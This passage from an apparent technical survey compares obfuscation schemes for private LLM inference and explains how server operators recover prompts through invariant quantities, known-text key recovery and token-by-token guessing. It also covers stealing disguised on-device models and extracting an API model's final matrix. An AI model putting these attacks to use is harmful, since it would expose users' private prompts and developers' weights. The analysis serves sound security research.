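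Speed is its clearest advantage. Scrambling DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus took about eight hours on a 96-core machine without GPUs, and a 14-billion-parameter model took under four minutes. The scrambled DeepSeek needed 19.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 19.1 for the original. Stronger keys can reduce accuracy. In BF16, accuracy collapsed when the random part of B had weight 3.0 instead of 0.3. Loss of precision is a more likely cause than numbers too large for the format, which Lin and colleagues blame, because BF16 covers about the same range as FP32 but stores fewer digits.

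### GELO: mixing tokens and unmixing them each time

GELO is meant for a data centre with a few GPUs that have a trusted execution environment and many that do not. The text and all secrets stay on a trusted GPU, and the attacker can read the memory of the other GPUs.

For each batch, the trusted GPU draws an invertible matrix A and sends out U = AH, where H holds the hidden vectors. The ordinary GPU returns UW, and the trusted one multiplies by A^-1. Here are two tokens with A = [1, 1], [1, 2] and W = [1, 0], [2, 1]:

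```
hidden vectors H      (1, 2)      (3, 4)
mixed, U = AH         (4, 6)      (7, 10)
UW                    (16, 6)     (27, 10)
A^-1 UW               (5, 2)      (11, 4)      =  HW
```

Softmax breaks this pattern. Suppose each token has score 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the correct weights are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73). To work on mixed values and return a mixed result, the server would need the weights

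```
A · softmax(S) · A^-1  =  [1, 0], [0.81, 0.46]
```

The second row sums to 1.27, but softmax always returns rows that sum to 1. The trusted GPU therefore has to unmix the queries, key vectors and values before it computes the scores. It also computes the normalizations and the whole feed-forward layer, and runs the first few layers and the last one by itself.

This limits how much work GELO can offload. Belikov and Fedotov count about 67 million multiplications per token in each block of Llama-2 7B for the four attention matrices, and 135 million for the feed-forward matrices. Even in the blocks that use GELO, about two thirds of these multiplications stay on the trusted GPU.

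GELO's results are exact apart from rounding. On 1,000 web texts, Llama-2 7B with GELO produced the same top token as the original model at every position in FP32, at 99.8% of positions in FP16 and at 98.8% in BF16.

Mixing and unmixing added 20% to 33% to the time of an unprotected transfer between two GPUs for batches of up to 4,096 tokens, and 50% for 8,192. But the transfer itself was slow, taking 14 milliseconds to copy the data for 512 tokens, compared with 0.44 for the matrix product. In a prototype with one trusted process and three outside GPUs, CodeLlama-7B handled 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 when it ran locally. Belikov and Fedotov attribute this to unoptimized communication software. Their measurements do not yet show that sending the work out is faster than keeping it on the trusted GPU.

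An orthogonal A is fast to invert, but it reveals how the coordinates vary together across the batch, because U^T U = H^T H. The trusted GPU can instead use a general invertible A, which increases rounding errors, or add "shield" rows of strong random noise before mixing. Belikov and Fedotov tested the shield rows against methods that separate mixed signals. With weak shields, the best 5% of recovered vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the true ones in batches of 256 or more. With 5% extra rows at ten times the normal length, the similarity fell below 0.28.

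A trained network with 60 million parameters did better at an easier task, recognizing which source texts were in a batch. With the same strong Gaussian shields, it assigned 50% of its probability to the right texts for Llama-2 embeddings, compared with 6% for guessing. Recovering individual vectors was harder, and success depended mainly on how many texts were in the batch. With 32 to 64 texts, the network did barely better than chance even without shields. With four texts and moderate shields, it reached 41%.

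These attacks all try to undo A, but an operator can also test guesses without undoing it. Every row of H is a weighted sum of the rows of U. The operator can guess the beginning of a prompt, compute its hidden vector with the public model and check whether it is such a sum. This check works even with shields or a general A, as long as the batch has fewer rows than each row has coordinates.

### What each scheme gives up

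| Scheme | Key | Exact? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIP | permutations of the coordinates and the vocabulary | yes, apart from rounding | use with public weights; independence from a developer who must not collude with the server; one round trip per token |
| ConjFormer | rotation of the stream, rotations in the heads, permutation of the hidden units | yes, once each normalization has a single gain | use with unmodified public weights, since the client must fine-tune in private; one round trip per token |
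| AloePri | near-orthogonal matrices in an enlarged dimension, shuffled rotary planes and relabelled tokens, with noise | no | exact output, with losses from zero to several points on benchmarks |
| GELO | a fresh invertible mixture of the tokens in each batch | yes, apart from rounding | independence from trusted hardware, which still does most of the work |

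## What the server can still read, and whether that limits every scheme

Every key that passes through an operation leaves some quantities unchanged, and the server can compute them. Each compatible group has a complete list of these quantities. An operator who can recognize a text from them does not need the key, so the number of possible keys is a poor measure of secrecy.

### What survives under each key

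This example uses three tokens, the first and last of which are the same word, under three different keys. The first key is R, the rotation with rows (−1, −2, −2)/3, (2, 1, −2)/3 and (2, −2, 1)/3. The second is C, the matrix from the discussion of LayerNorm that leaves the all-ones vector unchanged. The third is the permutation that moves the last coordinate to the front.

```
              original      rotation R     rotation C     permutation
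token 1       (1, 2, 6)     (5, −4, 0)     (0, 5, 4)      (6, 1, 2)
token 2       (4, 1, 1)     (0, −3, −3)    (3, 0, 3)      (1, 4, 1)
token 3       (1, 2, 6)     (5, −4, 0)     (0, 5, 4)      (6, 1, 2)
row sums      9, 6, 9       1, −6, 1       9, 6, 9        9, 6, 9
```

The row sums survive C and the permutation but not R. The Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between all the token vectors, is the same in all four columns:

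```
XX^T  =  [41, 12, 41],  [12, 18, 12],  [41, 12, 41]
```

Its diagonal contains the squared lengths. The squared distance between tokens 1 and 2 is 41 + 18 − 2 · 12 = 35. The distance between tokens 1 and 3 is zero, so the operator can see that a word repeats.

Nothing beyond the Gram matrix survives an arbitrary rotation. If two tables have the same Gram matrix, the map that sends each row of one to the matching row of the other preserves all lengths and angles, and every such map extends to an orthogonal matrix. Given only the vectors under a random rotation, an operator could therefore not tell the two tables apart. The other groups have complete lists too:

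| Key | What survives |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | which weighted sums of the token vectors are zero |
| Orthogonal matrices | the Gram matrix |
| Orthogonal matrices that send **1** to **1** or −**1** | the Gram matrix, and the row sums up to one common sign |
| Signed permutations | the set of columns, each up to its sign |
| Permutations of the coordinates | the set of columns, and so every value in the table |
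| Permutations of the tokens | the set of rows |
| New labels for the vocabulary | which positions hold the same token |

The server can read more when the secret key comes from a smaller group. A general invertible key hides the most, since a short prompt without repeated words usually has no vanishing sums for the server to read. But such a key works only on the values and, in models without RoPE, on the queries and key vectors.

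The operator can also read some properties of the original weights from the uploaded ones. Multiplying a weight matrix W by orthogonal keys to get Q^T W S preserves its singular values, the factors by which W stretches space along its principal directions. For W = [1, 0], [2, 1], these are 2.41 and 0.41 under every choice of Q and S. A single uploaded matrix reveals nothing else about W. But many matrices in a model share Q, and multiplying each one by its own transpose cancels S and leaves Q^T W W^T Q. From these products the operator can work out how the principal directions of one matrix lie relative to those of another. Permutations preserve much more, because every entry of W keeps its value and only changes its row and column.

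The server also computes intermediate results. Among these, the attention scores do not change, and the hidden units of the feed-forward layers change only in order.

### 43,250 bits and one known vector

A strong modern encryption key of 256 bits protects far better than a random permutation of 4,096 coordinates, even though the permutation takes about 43,250 bits to write down. The key stays secret even from someone who has many messages in both plain and encrypted form, whereas one such pair is usually enough to reveal the permutation. If the operator knows that token 1 is (1, 2, 6) and receives (6, 1, 2), the operator can find the permutation by matching the numbers. Token 2 would leave two possibilities, because it contains the number 1 twice.

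| Key for 4,096 coordinates | Size | Known vectors that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 43,250 bits | one, if all its entries differ |
| Signed permutation | 47,346 bits | one, if all its entries differ in absolute value and none is zero |
| One rotation angle in each of 2,048 fixed planes | 2,048 angles | one, if it is non-zero in every plane |
| Orthogonal matrix | 8,386,560 angles | 4,096 independent ones |

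In BF16, many of the 4,096 entries coincide, and the operator needs a few vectors instead of one.

Sweeney recovered signed permutations from real activations with a method that also tolerates small differences. It correlates each original coordinate with each scrambled one, using activations of the same tokens with and without the key, and then pairs the coordinates to maximize the total correlation. On TinyLlama-1.1B, 22 tokens were enough to recover the whole key, and the other models needed up to 500. The method must ignore the sign of each correlation when pairing, because a flipped coordinate is perfectly anti-correlated with its partner. When Sweeney left the signs in, he recovered only about half of the permutation on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Sweeney had both versions of every activation in these controlled tests, so they show how little known text an operator needs,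 but not how easily an operator can get it. Fixed instructions at the start of a prompt are one likely source of known text.

Recovering a rotation takes many more known vectors. Each independent known vector reveals the key in one more direction, so after 100 of them the key is still unknown in the other 3,996 dimensions. But an operator with the public embedding table can identify tokens long before the key is complete. Suppose the operator knows that token 1 is (1, 2, 6) and wants to identify token 2, which has a squared length of 18. Both (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) have that squared length, but their inner products with token 1 are 12 and 15. The operator can compute the true inner product from the rotated vectors. It is 12, so token 2 is (4, 1, 1).

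If the client keeps the embedding table private, an operator who knows a word in the text learns only that word's rotated vector. That vector reveals little about the key, but in a Llama model the same word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the operator can recognize it from then on. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that reusing a key or exposing known text may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tested, and note that a disclosed key compromises every session that used it.

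The November 2026 attack on KV-Cloak worked because the scheme rotates only separate coordinate pairs, even in the values, where RoPE doesn't require it. In a head of width 64, this leaves 32 unknown angles, and one known value vector reveals them all. An arbitrary orthogonal matrix of that size has 2,016 free angles, and one known vector fixes only 63 of them. Yi and colleagues point out that their proof relies on the paired rotations. An attacker would need 64 independent known vectors to recover a general rotation. An attacker who can submit text could probably collect them, but the published attack does not cover that case.

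Shuffles protect data only to the extent that an attacker can't tell them apart. *PermLLM* shuffles the coordinates inside each row as well as the rows, but repeated tokens still expose it in the same way as KV-Cloak. Once Yi and colleagues sorted the values within each row, a block of b tokens had only b distinguishable arrangements instead of b!.

### From surviving quantities to the text

These facts combine into an argument against a whole class of schemes:

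1. If the server runs the model's own operations on ordinary numbers and the answer has to be exact, the client can only use keys from the compatible groups.
2. The server can compute every quantity that those keys leave unchanged.
3. If the weights are public, the operator can compute the same quantities for any text they can think of.
4. The operator can therefore test a guess by comparing the two results.

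The operator does not learn the key at any point, so a larger key does not help.

AloePri is an exception to the first premise. It uses wider vectors than the original model, so its key is not a d-by-d matrix and belongs to none of the groups in the table. But the theorem of Tran and colleagues implies that an exact answer still requires the true attention scores, up to the order of the heads, so the operator can compare those instead.

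For the argument to matter in practice, different texts must also give different results, and the operator must be able to find the right guess. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, far too many to try. *PermLLM* mentions this kind of attack in its security analysis but assumes that it takes exponential computing power.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that it takes much less. In a model with a causal mask, the first token's vector in every layer depends only on that token. The operator can therefore find the first token by trying every token in the vocabulary, then find the second with the first in place, and so on. For 50 tokens this takes at most 5 million trials. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, by Pal, Choi and other members of the same team, reports that using a second language model to rank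 the likely next tokens reduces this to about 100 trials per token. Decoding a 50-token prompt then usually takes less than two minutes.

In tests on 1,000 prompts with Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack used vectors from several layers between the first and the twenty-sixth. It recovered nearly all prompts in full when the vectors were unprotected, when their order was shuffled, and when each vector had its own secret permutation of the coordinates. It undoes a coordinate permutation by comparing sorted values. When both kinds of shuffling were used together, it recovered slightly fewer prompts in full, but still recovered much of the rest. Vectors from different prompts were almost never close enough to confuse.

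These experiments did not include rotations. Under a rotation, the operator would make the same kind of comparison using lengths and inner products instead of sorted values. Yukhimchuk and colleagues found that in unmodified public models, lengths alone identify almost every token. In split inference, the operator doesn't need to guess whole prefixes, because the client sends the embeddings, each of which depends only on one token and possibly its position.

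Often the operator doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary either. Yi and colleagues wrote 100 artificial requests, each containing a password, card number, name or similar item, and gave their attack 100 candidates for each item. The attack used only the tokens recovered from KV-Cloak, without their order, and picked the right candidate 97.5% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

If the weights are public and a single server runs the whole model exactly on ordinary numbers, no choice of key can protect an ordinary prompt from an operator who tests guesses. Experiments confirm this for permutation keys in models with a causal mask. For rotations, the claim rests on the algebra and on simpler tests. A scheme can protect the prompt only if it drops at least one of these conditions.

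### Weights that the operator does not know

Private fine-tuning and secret weights both undermine the third premise. The operator still sees the unchanged quantities but cannot reliably compute them for a guessed text.

Fine-tuning requires the client to train the whole model, and it protects only to the extent that the new weights differ from the public ones. ConjFormer's tests suggest that this can work, but the evidence is incomplete. The weight-alignment attack put the right token among its 100 best candidates for 5.5% of tokens from GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Yukhimchuk and colleagues say that the distances between token vectors also remain visible, but their test on the embeddings compares only the vectors' lengths. An attack that matches distances between the received vectors to those in the public table could do better, since fine-tuning for a new subject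 does not necessarily change which words are close to each other.

Keeping the weights completely secret, as STIP does, goes further, but it makes the client depend on the developer who holds them. Pal and colleagues say their attack extends to STIP and a related scheme, Centaur, when the weights are closed.

Keeping the weights perfectly secret does not change the Gram matrix or the attention scores, so the operator can still see how long a text is, which words repeat and which earlier tokens each token attends to. Anyone with the scores could tell whether two clients sent the same document, provided both use the same model.

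### Fresh keys

Changing the key often is a good precaution against known text, as the tests on KV-Cloak showed. If the client uses a permutation for only one prompt, an operator who learns it afterwards gains little.

But new keys don't affect any of the four premises, because the surviving quantities are the same under every key. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, even a separate permutation for every token did not help. Each new coordinate key would also require the client to upload about 13 GB of altered weights for LLaMA2-7b. Keys that reorder the tokens can be changed without altering the weights, but they work only in models without a causal mask, or when trusted hardware computes the attention scores.

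Fresh keys can even help an attacker who wants the weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied schemes for protecting a company's private model on a customer's device. A small trusted area of the device handles the non-linear steps, and the ordinary processor multiplies by disguised weights. The secret is the model instead of the prompt, and the attacker is the device's owner. Several of the schemes regularly draw new disguises, but each one gives the attacker another view of the same matrix, and comparing four views was enough to remove one of the masks.

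### Noise

If the client accepts small errors, the computation is no longer exact and the first premise no longer holds. Whether this helps depends on how far the wrong guesses are from the right one. Yi and colleagues show that if all vectors have length 1 and the right guess scores higher than every wrong one by a margin γ in inner product, it still scores highest when noise moves the observed vector by less than γ/2.

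In thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so the margin is often large. Random noise also spreads over all directions, so only a small part of it points toward any particular wrong guess. Weak noise therefore doesn't defeat a comparison of whole vectors, though it is enough to defeat a comparison of lengths, because many vectors in a large vocabulary have nearly the same length.

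*Hidden No More* reports that its attack stays effective against several noise-based defences. The attack already has to tolerate rounding differences, so Pal and colleagues accept a guess when its distance from the observed vector falls below a threshold, which they set using a few training prompts. AloePri has the best results for noise, but it also relies on secret matrices and shuffled heads, and one attack still recovered up to a quarter of the tokens.

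### Trusted hardware and additional servers

If trusted hardware computes the normalizations, activation functions and attention weights, the server only multiplies matrices. Linear layers work with any invertible key, and the hardware can use a different one for every product. It can also add a random matrix R to the input, let the server compute (X + R)W, and subtract RW. If R is large enough and never reused, the server learns practically nothing about X.

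The difficulty is the cost. Computing RW takes as much work as computing XW, so the trusted hardware saves nothing unless it prepares these products in advance during idle time. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem for masks on the weights, and it explains why practical schemes use cheaper disguises. They examined seven of these and found that all of them fit one formula:

```
W  →  (W + S + L) D Π
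```

S changes a small fraction of the entries, L is a mask confined to a few directions, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. None of these steps mixes the columns of W, so each column largely keeps its direction. An attacker can match these directions to those of a public model from which the private one was derived. Zhou and colleagues did this for BERT, a vision transformer and two small Qwen models. After further training on less than 1% of the task's data, their copies performed much like the originals.

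They then propose two more steps that mix rows and columns. These steps reduced the copies' accuracy, on average, to what an attacker could reach without seeing any weights. But they tested only the attack they already had, without adapting it to the new scheme, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

GELO, which protects prompts, also leaves most of the work on its trusted GPU. The client must also trust the hardware's maker and a lot of software. Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that such systems can leak information through timing.

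Another way to avoid the conclusion is to make the second premise false by giving no server the whole table. *Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, divides the token vectors among several machines. Normalization and the feed-forward layer work on each token separately, so each machine can process its own rows. A second group of machines computes the attention between pairs of portions, and the first group combines the partial results into the exact answer.

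A machine that sees only some rows has to guess all the missing tokens between two of them at once. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, crossing a gap of five tokens takes up to 10^27 trials. For comparison, here are the costs for one prompt of 128 tokens on BERT-Base:

| Method | Time | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.09 s | not given |
| *Cascade*, 18 machines | 0.74 s | 0.076 GB |
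| Puma, a cryptographic system | 33.9 s | 10.8 GB |

Large gaps stop the exhaustive search, but a machine can still try to fill them in from context. Thomas and colleagues trained a model to do this from vectors after the first layer and scored its output with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the true text on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.70 with four machines each holding every fourth token, and 0.19 with twelve machines holding groups of eight neighbouring tokens. Every machine can read the input tokens it receives, so a short secret such as a name may appear in full on one of them. The protection also depends on the machines' operators not pooling their data. Thomas and colleagues describe it as statistical security and do not claim a proof.

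The argument does not apply to cryptographic protocols, because their servers do not compute on readable numbers. These protocols remain slow for large models. According to Thomas and colleagues, Puma takes about 5 minutes to run Llama-2-7B once on a 128-token prompt.

### What the same symmetries hide from an API user

The rotations that fail to hide a prompt from the server do hide something about the model from its users. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the last matrix, W_vocab, a user can work out if they can only send prompts to a company's model and receive scores.

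The scores for a prompt are n W_vocab, where n is the final normalized vector. There may be 100,000 scores, but n has only a few thousand coordinates, so all score vectors lie in a space of that lower dimension. A user who collects scores for enough prompts can find this space, which determines W_vocab up to an unknown invertible matrix. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to do this for two OpenAI models, and found that n has 1,024 coordinates in ada and 2,048 in babbage. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after learning of the attack.

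No number of prompts can remove the last uncertainty. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix. A model whose residual stream carries Q, with all its weights adjusted and Q^T W_vocab as its last matrix, gives the same scores for every prompt:

```
(nQ)(Q^T W_vocab)  =  n W_vocab
```

Carlini and colleagues conclude that a user cannot determine W_vocab exactly. Their proof covers RMSNorm, including its gains and the constant ε. For LayerNorm, they require Q to map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative, which is the same condition that limits a client's keys.

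A user can, however, narrow the unknown matrix from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one. After the final normalization, with its gains absorbed into W_vocab, all vectors have practically the same length and lie on a sphere. W_vocab stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape provides the missing constraint. For a model of width 2,048, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 4.2 million to 2.1 million. But the method requires about 2.1 million score vectors and an equally large system of equations, so Carlini and colleagues used it only on a very small model, Pythia-14M.

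The user ends up with another Gram matrix, W_vocab^T W_vocab, which contains the inner products between the output vectors of all the tokens. The company's choice of coordinates stays hidden from the user, just as the client's stays hidden from a server, but the user can see which tokens the model treats as similar.
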